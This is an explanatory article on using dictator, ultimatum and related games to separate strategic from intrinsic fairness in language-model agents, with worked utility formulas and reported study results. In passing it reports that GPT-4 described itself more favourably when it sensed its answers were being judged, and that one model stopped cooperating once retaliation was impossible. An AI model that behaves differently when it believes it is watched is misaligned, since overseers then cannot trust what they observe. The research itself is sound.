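# Strategic and Intrinsic Fairness in AI Agents: What Behavioral-Economics Games Can Show

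## The games and the question they are meant to answer

Behavioral economists use small games about dividing money to study why people share. Researchers now give the same games to AI agents. Most of these agents are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text and will make a choice when prompted.

The games are useful because the same fair act can have different causes. Suppose agents A and B each have 100 units to divide with a stranger, and each offers 50. Agent A offers half because the stranger would probably reject less, leaving both with nothing. Agent B would give half even if the stranger could not reject the offer. Agent A's fairness is strategic, meaning that it depends on the return the agent expects, while Agent B's is intrinsic, meaning that it persists when the agent expects no return.

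Someone who saw only the two splits could not tell the agents apart. But once sharing no longer benefits them, only agent B keeps sharing. This difference matters wherever an AI agent buys, negotiates or allocates on somebody's behalf and the other side cannot retaliate. People seem to care about this case in particular. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,658 participants judged how socially appropriate various decisions were. When the recipient had no way to respond, participants judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate from a language model than from a human, including every split that left the divider with more than the recipient.

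How a model plays the last round of a repeated game can hint at whether its fairness is strategic or intrinsic. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude's training made cooperation an end in itself, but grants that the model may simply not be inclined to calculate how a known last round changes its incentives. The estimates are rough because the newest models played each game only once against each opponent.

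### The rules and the self-interested predictions

Four games are meant to separate the two kinds of fairness more cleanly. In their standard one-shot form, the players meet once, usually anonymously, so a fair act cannot earn a later favor or a good reputation. Economists then work out what a player would do if it cared only about its own payoff and expected the other players to do the same. They use backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last decision in the game, then moving to the decision before it and taking the later choice as known.

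**The dictator game.** One player divides a sum and the other must take the result. If the dictator keeps 70 of 100 units and gives 30, those are the final payoffs. With a single decision, backward induction has a single step, and the prediction is to keep 100 and give nothing. (People commonly give a fifth or more.)

**The ultimatum game.** A proposer offers to divide a sum with a responder, who can accept the division or veto it, leaving both with nothing. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) have the proposer divide a sum *p* into *x* for itself and *y* for the responder, so that *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder then sets δ to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), and the payoffs are δ*x* and δ*y*. If the proposer offers 30 out of 100, acceptance gives the proposer 70 and the responder 30, and rejection gives both 0.

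Backward induction starts with the responder, who compares *y* with nothing and accepts any positive offer. The proposer, knowing this, offers the smallest positive amount: 1 unit, keeping 99. (An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, so a second solution exists one unit away.)

Suppose the responder plans to reject any offer below 50. The proposer's best reply is to offer 50, and neither player gains by changing plans alone, so the equal split is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument supports any other division. Game theorists use the backward step to rule these equilibria out, through a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires each plan to be the best one at every point the game could reach. After an offer of 20, a self-interested responder would not carry out the threat to reject, because they would give up 20 by doing so.

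Human responders do reject low offers, often enough that proposers can expect to earn more by offering more. Güth and Kocher therefore consider the rejections a bigger problem for the self-interested prediction than the fair offers, which may be shrewd. A responder who refuses money in a one-shot game gets nothing in return.

Experimenters can show the responder an actual offer or ask in advance for its acceptance threshold, the smallest share it will take. The second method assumes that a responder that accepts 30 would also accept 40. This assumption holds for most people, though a few refuse offers of more than half.

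**Third-party punishment.** An uninvolved observer watches a dictator divide a sum and may pay to reduce the dictator's payoff. Suppose the dictator keeps 90 of 100 units and gives 10 to the recipient. The observer has 50 units, and each unit it spends takes 3 from the dictator. If it spends 20, the observer and the dictator each have 30, and the recipient still has 10. The observer gains nothing by spending, so the prediction is that it spends nothing and that the dictator, expecting this, keeps all 100.

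**The hidden-payoff game.** This is a dictator game in which the dictator does not know how its choice affects the recipient unless it chooses to find out. A coin toss that the dictator does not see picks one of two columns for the recipient:

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, if heads | Recipient gets, if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Before choosing, the dictator may look at the coin for free. A self-interested dictator takes X whatever the coin shows, so it has no reason to look. A dictator who wants the recipient to do well has a reason, because the coin shows which option pays the recipient more. If the dictator doesn't look, the recipient gets 30 on average under either option. If it looks and then picks Y on heads and X on tails, the recipient always gets 50, and the dictator's own average falls only from 60 to 55.

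List (2007) points out in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* that each of these predictions assumes both that players reason as game theory describes and that they care only about their own money. A dictator who gives 30 may reason well and also value the recipient's income. A language model that departs from the prediction may instead have misread the rules or never worked through the steps.

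### How a language model becomes a player

To use a model as a subject, researchers write the game out as text. Chat models usually take a system prompt, which sets the model's role for the whole conversation, and a user prompt, which gives the task. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used very short prompts for the dictator game. Their system prompt reads "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." In the user prompt, they ask the model to divide $100 and to answer only with the whole number of dollars it gives away.

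This short prompt leaves out two facts, that the players meet only once and that the recipient has no say, so the model has to supply them itself. The ultimatum version adds the veto, but it also changes the role from "decision maker" to "proposer", so either change could explain a difference between the two answers. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) instead asked for scenarios that explained why the parties would meet only once and why the recipient had to accept.

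Each run of a one-shot game needs a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no record of earlier runs. Most games in Affonso's design, by contrast, last ten rounds, and the prompt lists every earlier move and announces the total number of rounds. A fair offer early in such a series can still benefit the agent in later rounds, so the results do not carry over directly to one-shot play.

A model can answer the same prompt differently because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and software then draws one. Researchers therefore repeat the prompt and study the distribution of answers. A hundred runs measure the tendencies of one model, so they are not equivalent to a hundred independent participants.

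A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how varied the draws are. If the model gives token *i* a score zᵢ, the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/*T*). At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and as *T* approaches 0 the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Temperature alone can change a result. For example, a model that gives 50 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at *T* = 1 gives 40 on average. The same model gives about 47 on average at *T* = 0.5, and almost exactly 50 when *T* is near 0. Affonso used a temperature of 1 throughout.

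Zhang and colleagues computed the average gift directly instead of drawing samples. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. This works when the first token is the decision, but many newer systems do not answer that way. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests and can reply at once. A reasoning model is also trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps first, and its decision depends on those steps. A prompt that permits only a number may therefore measure something different in the two kinds of model. Affonso tested both kinds, allowing up to 16,384 tokens of output for "thinking" models and 4,096 for the rest.

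Researchers can also add a persona prompt, an instruction about what kind of person or player to be. Zhang and colleagues inserted a single word before "decision maker" and tested the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta. With no persona, the model gave 46.4% of the money on average, close to the 49.1% it gave with "generous". With "selfish", it gave 22.1%, less than half the amount it gave with no persona. A gift under a persona prompt is therefore evidence of how the model follows that instruction, and only weak evidence of what it would do without one.

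### How the games came to AI testing

By Güth and Kocher's account, the ultimatum experiment began with a small grant of 1,000 German marks, which Werner Güth received through a workshop in September 1977. Earlier studies had found that people often divided rewards fairly, and Güth wanted to know whether they would still do so in the simplest form of strategic interaction. He published the results with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze in 1982. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that 21 proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half. A week later the average was 32%, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

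Those offers could reflect fairness or fear of the veto. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) removed the veto. They let 161 students choose between splitting $20 evenly with an anonymous classmate and keeping $18 of it, and 122 split it evenly. List later called this choice hypothetical, but the experimenters paid eight randomly drawn pairs. A second stage was a forerunner of third-party punishment experiments. Students could share $10 equally with someone who had split evenly or $12 equally with someone who had kept $18, and 74% took $5 instead of $6 to reward the fair person and leave the unfair one with nothing.

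The students had only two options, so the experiment could not show how much they would have given if free to choose. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, let dictators choose among many amounts and compared the dictator and ultimatum games directly, with and without real payment. When players earned real money, the results of the two games differed significantly, and the researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain the ultimatum offers. Most later attempts to separate strategic from intrinsic fairness, in people or in machines, build on this comparison. Results from the unpaid ultimatum game were not replicable, which is a difficulty for tests on language models that never receive the money.

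The first language-model versions date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now many generations old. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, first posted in August 2022, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) described a $10 ultimatum game between two named people, such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang, and had the model complete the sentence about whether the responder accepts, using 10,000 pairs of names. The largest model they tested on the game, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted offers of $0 or $1, much as people do. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. Because the models were completing a sentence about what someone else would do, the results show how well they predict people, but not how they would divide money as players themselves.

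Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) had a similar aim. It treated models as stand-ins for human subjects and found that giving them different social preferences changed how they played simple dictator games. Guo's *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (May 2023) had models play the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. According to the survey *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), Guo's agents, like people, were more likely to accept higher offers.

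Researchers who borrowed the games did not always keep the original rules. Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers and a GPT-3 model write everyday stories to replace the bare sums of money. Human checkers accepted only 29% of the model's dictator and ultimatum stories. The team also found it very hard to explain within a story why the proposer should lose its share after a rejection, so in their version the proposer keeps it. Under that rule, a responder who refuses gives up its own money without reducing the proposer's. The refusal may still express offense at a low offer, but it does not punish the proposer, who therefore has no reason to fear it.

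## Intrinsic fairness and the motives that look like it

In any game, an agent's fair behavior is strategic if it stops when the agent no longer gains anything from being fair and knows this, and intrinsic if it continues.

An agent's fairness can be partly intrinsic and partly strategic. Suppose an agent offers 45 of 100 units when the responder can reject the offer, but gives 30 when the recipient has no veto. The agent still gives 30 units when it gets nothing in return, so only the other 15 depend on a return.

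The agent's knowledge matters because an agent that wrongly fears a veto will give for strategic reasons. Language models sometimes seem to reason this way. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, used a version of the dictator game in which the recipient could refuse the gift, but the dictator would then keep everything. Microsoft's Phi 4 gave 40% and explained that offers of about that size "are commonly accepted". Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, noted that a rejection would leave it with the entire pot, but still offered 45%, partly to give the other player a reason to accept. If these explanations reflect the real causes of the models' choices, which they may not, part of the giving was strategic, even though giving nothing was the most profitable choice.

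### Seven reasons to give without a return

The definition does not include a reason why fairness persists. Suppose an agent gives 50 of 100 units in a one-shot dictator game, knowing that the recipient cannot respond. At least seven motives could produce that gift, and each leads to different behavior when the situation changes.

| Motive | Why the agent gives 50 | A revealing change | What the agent then does |
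|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient's outcome | It values what the recipient ends up with | Both players start with equal sums, and each unit given becomes three | Still gives |
| Inequality aversion | It dislikes unequal payoffs | The recipient starts out richer than the agent | Gives nothing |
| Warm glow | It finds the act of giving rewarding | The experimenter will bring the recipient up to 50 anyway | Still gives |
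| Norm-following | It does what people consider appropriate | People in this setting approve of keeping the money | Keeps the money |
| Image concern | It wants to appear fair | Nobody can find out what it chose | Gives less |
| Obedience to a trained rule | Its training rewarded even splits | An even split would leave the recipient far ahead | Still splits evenly |
| Imitation of human text | It reproduces what people usually do | People in this setting approve of giving 50 but actually give 10 | Gives 10 |

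No single change isolates one motive from the other six. An agent with a trained rule, for example, would also keep giving if the experimenter promised to top up the recipient. Researchers need to look at how the agent responds to several changes.

Concern for the recipient and inequality aversion are easy to confuse because both are about the final payoffs. *Direct Tests* describes a human experiment that distinguishes them. The dictator and the recipient each start with $10, and the experimenters triple whatever the dictator gives, so a gift of $1 leaves the dictator with $9 and the recipient with $13. Someone who cares how much the recipient gets may think this worthwhile, but someone who only dislikes inequality will give nothing because the payoffs are already equal.

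Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, changed the starting amounts in a game where one player decides whether to trust another, who may then share. When the trusting player started with twice as much, the frequency of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. Inequality aversion would produce that drop, but a fixed rule to share would not. But the players also came to expect less generosity from each other, which may account for some of the change.

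The case of the topped-up recipient in the table separates warm glow from both of these motives. If the recipient will end up with 50 whatever the agent does, a gift makes the agent poorer without helping the recipient. It would narrow the gap between them, but few people would give up their own money just to do that.

Norm-following and imitation can lead to different behavior because people do not always do what they approve of. People commonly give a fifth or more in dictator games, but participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* rated giving half as the most appropriate choice, above giving six or seven tenths. An agent that copies typical behavior should therefore give well under half, while an agent that follows the norm should give exactly half.

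Simple imitation of human behavior does badly on this test. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no model's dictator gifts matched the human average, and only one of the twelve models matched the average human ultimatum offer of 40%. Models may still imitate what people say is right, since much human text discusses it.

A more direct test is to tell a model what people do and see whether its own choices follow. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two older models. They described two invented currencies of equal value and told the models that people preferred 11 units of one to 12 of the other. The models then favored payoffs in the popular currency, though less so when this meant giving up more. A similar bias appeared when they were told something uninformative,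 such as that people preferred 12 units of one currency to 11 of the other. The experiment did not involve sharing, but a researcher could adapt it by telling a model that earlier dictators gave 10% and seeing whether it gives less than it otherwise would.

Image concern is harder to remove for a language model than for a person. The experimenters in *Direct Tests* used a double-blind procedure, so that neither they nor the other subjects could link a choice to the person who made it. A language model's answer, by contrast, is exactly what the experimenter records. Cook and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when it recognized that someone might be judging its answers. (Image concern may also explain why some people avoid learning how their choices affect others.)

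Developers train chat models partly on human ratings of their answers, and Cook and colleagues expect this to favor answers that look fair. A model could learn something close to a rule to split things evenly. In an ordinary dictator game, such a rule would look like inequality aversion. But if the recipient already had 200 units, an inequality-averse agent would keep all 100 of its own units, whereas an agent applying the rule would still give away 50.

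People have rule-like motives too. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models a person who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This person has a reason not to reject an offer they would have made, because if everyone made that offer and rejected it, everyone would end up with nothing.

### The Fehr-Schmidt model

Inequality aversion has received the most mathematical attention of these motives. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, expressed it in a formula that researchers now fit to language models. Let *x* be the agent's own payoff and *y* the other player's. The agent's utility, the quantity that its choices are supposed to maximize, is

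*U* = *x* − *a* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *a* is the weight on being behind and *b* is the weight on being ahead. Only one penalty can apply at a time. If the agent has 70 units and the other player has 30, the agent is ahead by 40, so its utility is 70 − 40*b*. If both weights are zero, the agent's utility equals its own payoff.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no greater than *a*, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that *b* is at least 0 and less than 1. An agent with *b* = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce its lead by a dollar, which they consider very implausible.

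**When a dictator gives half.** Suppose the dictator gives a share *s* of a sum of 1, where *s* is at most one half. The dictator keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so

*U* = (1 − *s*) − *b*(1 − 2*s*) = (1 − *b*) + (2*b* − 1)*s*

Each unit given costs the dictator one unit but narrows the gap by two. Utility therefore rises with *s* only if 2*b* is greater than 1, or *b* > 0.5. In that case the dictator goes all the way to half, and then stops, because giving more would cost money and also put the dictator behind. If *b* is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing. For example, with 100 units and *b* = 0.6, keeping everything has a utility of 100 − 60 = 40, and an even split has a utility of 50. With *b* = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 60 and beats the even split. (At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent between all gifts up to half.)

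In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt accept that this refutes the prediction that dictators either keep everything or give half. They suggest that the penalty for being ahead is not strictly proportional to the size of the lead, which would allow for gifts in between.

**When a responder accepts.** A responder offered a share *s* below one half would be behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting has a utility of *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*), and rejecting has a utility of 0, because both players then get nothing. The responder accepts if

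*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, or *s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*)

If *a* = 1, the acceptance threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Out of 100 units, an offer of 40 puts the responder behind by 20, so accepting has a utility of 40 − 20 = 20. An offer of 30 puts the responder behind by 40, so accepting has a utility of 30 − 40 = −10 and the responder rejects it. The threshold rises with *a* but never reaches one half. A responder who is offered half or more always accepts, because *b* is below 1 and the utility lost from being ahead is therefore always less than the utility of the money.

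The two games therefore measure different things. A dictator's gift depends on *b*, and a responder's threshold depends on *a*.

A proposer's offer in the ultimatum game is harder to interpret. A proposer with *b* below 0.5 who knows that the responder's threshold is one third will offer one third, whether *b* is 0 or 0.4. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) nonetheless estimates *b* from models' average ultimatum offers, treating larger offers as a sign of greater guilt about being ahead. But a model that cared only about its own payoff and feared rejection could make the same offers.

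Estimates of these weights in humans vary a great deal. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found average weights of 0.467 on being behind and 0.331 on being ahead (*b*). A responder with the average weight would accept offers of about 24% or more. A dictator with the average weight would give nothing, but many people are well above the average. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt proposed to match earlier experiments, 40% of people have *b* = 0.6 and would give half.

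### What Cook and colleagues found in language models

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They ranged from Mistral v0.3, with 7 billion parameters, to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion. All are now well behind the best models.

The researchers also used a "pie game" as a check alongside their dictator game. One player divides a sum into two accounts, and the other chooses which account to take. Even a selfish divider should split the sum equally, because the other player will take the larger account. All eight models with reported results split it roughly in half. This makes their dictator gifts easier to interpret, because the models can at least find the profitable division in a simple game.

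In the dictator game, most models also gave close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. Google's Gemma 3 always gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little or nothing.

The researchers then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to these choices. They report the weights as logarithms and use the Greek letters the opposite way round from Fehr and Schmidt. Converted to ordinary numbers, the weights are:

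| | Weight on being ahead (*b*) | Weight on being behind (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| People (Nunnari and Pozzi) | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Gemma 3 is missing from the table because its choices never varied. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model in the table except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are, but they seem to have used the wrong human figure. They compare the models' weights on being ahead with a human figure of about 0.42, but in the version of the meta-analysis they cite, Nunnari and Pozzi give 0.426 as the weight on being behind. Nunnari and Pozzi's figure for being ahead is 0.290, which widens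 the gap between models and people.

The exact sizes of the models' estimated weights, *a* and *b*, mean little, however. In the fitted formula, the probability of each gift is proportional to exp(*U*/λ), where λ is a noise parameter that controls how random the answers are. As the gift grows, *U*/λ rises at a rate of (2*b* − 1)/λ up to one half and falls at a rate of (1 + 2*a*)/λ after that. Those two rates can be estimated from the choices, but they depend on three unknown numbers, so many combinations fit equally well. For Mistral v0.3, the published estimates are *b* = 1.81, *a* = 1.66 and λ = 0.34, but *b* = 0.89, *a* = 0.14 and λ = 0.10 would give each gift almost the same probability. The choices do show that *b* is above 0.5 for the models that cluster around half, which is enough to put them above the human average.

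#### How far a new description moved the gifts

Several models behaved differently when asked to advise the dictator instead of playing the role. Mistral Small 3.2 gave about 51% as Player A but recommended giving about 6% as an adviser. Llama 4 Scout went from about 45% to 1%. The change of role may not be the reason, because the adviser prompt also gave Player A's objective as getting as many points as possible. The models may have just followed that instruction.

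The researchers also disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader decides what discount to offer a buyer, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs have the same structure as in the dictator game, with the discount in place of the gift. Neither Llama 4 model offered a discount.

The results for OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are more informative, because both had recommended giving slightly more than half even as advisers. In one version of a story about a landlord who can reduce a tenant's rent, both offered only about 6%. But Phi 4 still offered about 53% in a story about selling leftover yen to an acquaintance, and Gemma 3, which had given nothing in the plain game, offered about 12% in the landlord story.

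If the models cared only about how the payoffs were distributed, the disguises should have made no difference. Norm-following explains the drop better, since people expect an even split when two players divide a pot but do not expect a landlord to halve the rent. Recall of published research may also contribute. Cook and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the disguises seemed to work partly by making the models rely less on their knowledge of dictator and ultimatum games. Concern for the recipient also remains a possible motive, because a model might reasonably care less about an institutional currency buyer than about another player.

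Personas had less effect than the disguises. Differences between the 60 detailed personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts but no more than 6% in any other model's. Directly altering the models' internal activations also changed their gifts.

### Whether a fitted formula reveals a motive

Three programs could always give half in a dictator game for different reasons. One dislikes inequality, another applies a rule to split evenly, and the third repeats the answer that people most often call fair. Fitting the Fehr-Schmidt formula to their gifts would give *b* above 0.5 for all three, so the fit can't show why a program gives half.

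The economists who use the formula largely accept this. Fehr and Schmidt write that their model does not explain why the weights are positive. A person may dislike inequality itself, or may be reacting to the good or bad intentions that an unequal division reveals. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit essentially any behavior in their dictator game.

The formula also affects which motive generosity is attributed to. Cook and colleagues' version has no term for valuing the recipient's payoff, so generosity of any kind shows up as inequality aversion. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) included separate terms for the other player's payoff and for inequality. It tested three newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, on a broad set of one-shot choices.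 Without a persona, the models weighted the other player's payoff about as heavily as their own, and their inequality weights were close to zero. A formula with only inequality terms could not have detected this pattern. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks.

A fitted formula can still be useful if it predicts what an agent will do in situations it wasn't fitted to. Someone who wants to know how an AI agent will treat a counterparty needs that prediction more than a theory of the agent's motives. Successful predictions also narrow down the motives. An agent with *b* = 0.6 should give half in a standard dictator game and nothing in the tripled game, where both players start with $10. An agent that splits its own money evenly by rule would give $5 in the tripled game, so the prediction would fail. Fehr and Schmidt suggested this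 kind of test, in which a person's weights are estimated in one experiment and checked against the same person's behavior in others.

With people, the results are mixed. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used existing experimental data to estimate how much weight people put on inequality and on rule-like morality, then used those weights to predict behavior in the dictator and ultimatum games. They predicted that two types of people would reject low offers, those who would give nothing as dictators and those who would give a lot. Earlier experiments had found the same two types. But their predicted amounts were lower than the observed ones, especially for acceptance thresholds, and they regard the exercise as mainly qualitative.

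Abels and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They compared the one-shot choices with play in three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner, and they told the model the partner's strategy. One was a public goods game, in which each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the pair.

To check the method, they used persona prompts to tell the models what to value and then tried to recover those values from the models' choices. This worked fairly well for selfishness and altruism. On a scale from 0 (only the model's own payoff counts) to 1 (only the partner's counts), models told to be entirely selfish averaged 0.05 across the games, and models told to care only about the partner averaged 0.93. The games also affected the environment, and the method was less consistent at recovering how much the models valued it. Models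 told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

When the models had no persona, the formula fitted to their one-shot choices predicted their play in the games poorly. The models that had weighted both payoffs about equally now put almost no weight on the partner's, and they earned more for themselves than the formula predicted. Formulas fitted to one of the games partly predicted play in the others. For these three models, generosity in one-shot sharing tasks did not reliably predict how they would treat a partner over several rounds.

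## What payoffs and self-interest mean for an AI agent

Each of these games assumes that the player wants the money. Economists make this plausible for human players by paying them. The practice is based on induced value theory, under which a large enough payment gives subjects a known reason to prefer more money, whatever else they care about. A language model that "keeps $60" receives no money and could not spend it if it did.

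Promises of money also seem to have little effect on models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how closely models' choices matched those of someone maximizing a consistent set of preferences. Removing the payment scheme from the prompts lowered a GPT model's score on choices about risk by only 0.004. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tasks economists use to measure how hard people work, and offering money had no detectable effect on their performance. The models may already have been doing as well as they could, so this does not prove that they were indifferent to money. Still, neither result suggests that a promised payment motivates a model as it would a person.

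This matters because a gift is only strong evidence of fairness if it costs the giver something. The Fehr-Schmidt formula gives the agent's own payoff a fixed weight of 1. Suppose that the weight is *v* instead. A dictator who gives a share *s* of a sum of 1, up to one half, then has a utility of

*U* = *v*(1 − *s*) − *b*(1 − 2*s*) = (*v* − *b*) + (2*b* − *v*)*s*

and gives half whenever *b* is greater than *v*/2. If *v* = 1, this requires *b* > 0.5, as before. If *v* = 0.1, a *b* of 0.06 is enough: out of 100 units, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and an even split is worth 5. If *v* = 0, the slightest dislike of being ahead produces an even split, with or without a veto. Such an agent's fairness is intrinsic by definition, because it expects no return. But the fairness is also free, and it may disappear when the agent has to divide something it needs.

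### Four readings of "you keep $60"

A model could interpret these words in at least four ways. One is to treat the money as a real reward, in which case an agent that gives away $40 is giving up something it wants, as a person would be.

Dollars may be the wrong reward to test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tried rewards that a model might have more use for. Nine models chose between a sure number of game tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. At first the tokens had no meaning, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about how people value money. Later prompts said the final number of tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores (processors for running AI) the model would get for future tasks, or how strongly its later answers would be steered toward helpfulness. When a person received the tokens instead, each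 was worth $10.

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of the 42 comparisons that met the researchers' quality criteria, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them toward greater caution. People also tend to be more cautious when the stakes are real, but Mikaelson and colleagues cannot say whether the models took these stakes to be real. The models may simply have learned from human text that important decisions call for care.

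A model could also treat the dollars as a score. A prompt full of numbers looks like a problem with a correct answer, so a model that keeps all $100 may just be maximizing the score. That choice is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who needed the money. A gift is better evidence because it lowers the score, unless the model is responding as if a grader rewards fairness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much as we would expect if it treated payoffs as a score. Its choices matched those of a player with no aversion to risk whether the tokens went to itself, a person or another AI, and none of the added consequences changed them. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly make such choices by calculating expected value.

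On another reading, "you" is a character that the model plays. The character might be a subject in an experiment, a shrewd trader or the polite assistant that the model's developers trained, and the model makes the choice that suits that character. A gift then shows how the model portrays the character. This can still be useful to know, because a model that plays the polite assistant in the experiment may also do so at work. But the generosity could disappear when the role changes, as some of it did under Zhang and colleagues' "selfish" persona.

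Finally, the model may assume the money belongs to its user, who could spend it. An agent that keeps $60 for its user may then be loyal rather than selfish, and if it gives away $40, it is being generous with someone else's money. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens, even when the tokens had no stated use. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 treated the gamble as worth 9.6 tokens when playing for itself but about 7.8 when choosing for a person.

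### Playing for itself and advising a person

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied whose money was at stake in the ultimatum game. They gave six models sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to divide. The model either played on its own behalf or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. This makes 16 combinations for each model. The researchers ran each one 50 times, starting from a fresh context every time, and asked for a short explanation along with the amounts. They discarded incomplete answers and answers in which the amounts did not add up. (Their totals, from 779 to 1,600 answers per model, suggest that some combinations had more than 50 runs. They had begun with 100 and cut the number because the answers varied so little.)

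| Model | Average offer (% of the sum) | Change when advising a person (points) | Change when the sum is ten times larger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | −10.2 | +0.3* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | −1.1* | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1 | −12.8 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −71.6 | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | +0.9* | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −5.3 | −13.2 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

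People typically offer 40% to 50%. GPT-5 mini came closest to the self-interested prediction, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B offered more than they kept.

Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% is similar to what people offer, but it combines two very different behaviors. With $10 to divide with another AI, the model offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person, according to the researchers' regression. Gemma 3's average also combines different behaviors, and the gap between them reversed when the stakes rose. Against another AI, it offered about half of $10 when it played for itself and advised a person to offer almost nothing. With $10,000, its fitted offers were about 5% when it played for itself and 86% when it advised a person.

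One explanation for Llama's drop is that the money did not affect its choices until a person stood to receive it. If so, its 92% offers are weak evidence of how it would bargain for a user. The advice prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it opens by asking for help with "an economic problem", which could prompt textbook reasoning regardless of whose money it is. The prompt does not tell the model to earn as much as possible, unlike the adviser prompt that Cook and colleagues used, so such an instruction cannot explain the drop.

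The veto makes the high offers harder to interpret as well. A model might offer 92% to avoid rejection, a concern that often appeared in the models' explanations. All six models are also much less advanced than those in use in late 2026, and newer models may not show the strong effect of playing for a person. In Mikaelson and colleagues' newer sample, four of the nine models did not meaningfully distinguish between beneficiaries when the tokens had no stated use, although the task involved risk rather than sharing.

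How an agent ought to divide its user's money depends partly on what people expect of it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measured these expectations in September 2025 with 1,153 people in the UK. They rated every way of splitting £10 in a dictator game and could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which rewarded them for reporting the shared norm instead of their private opinion. Some read that a person had made the split, and others read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

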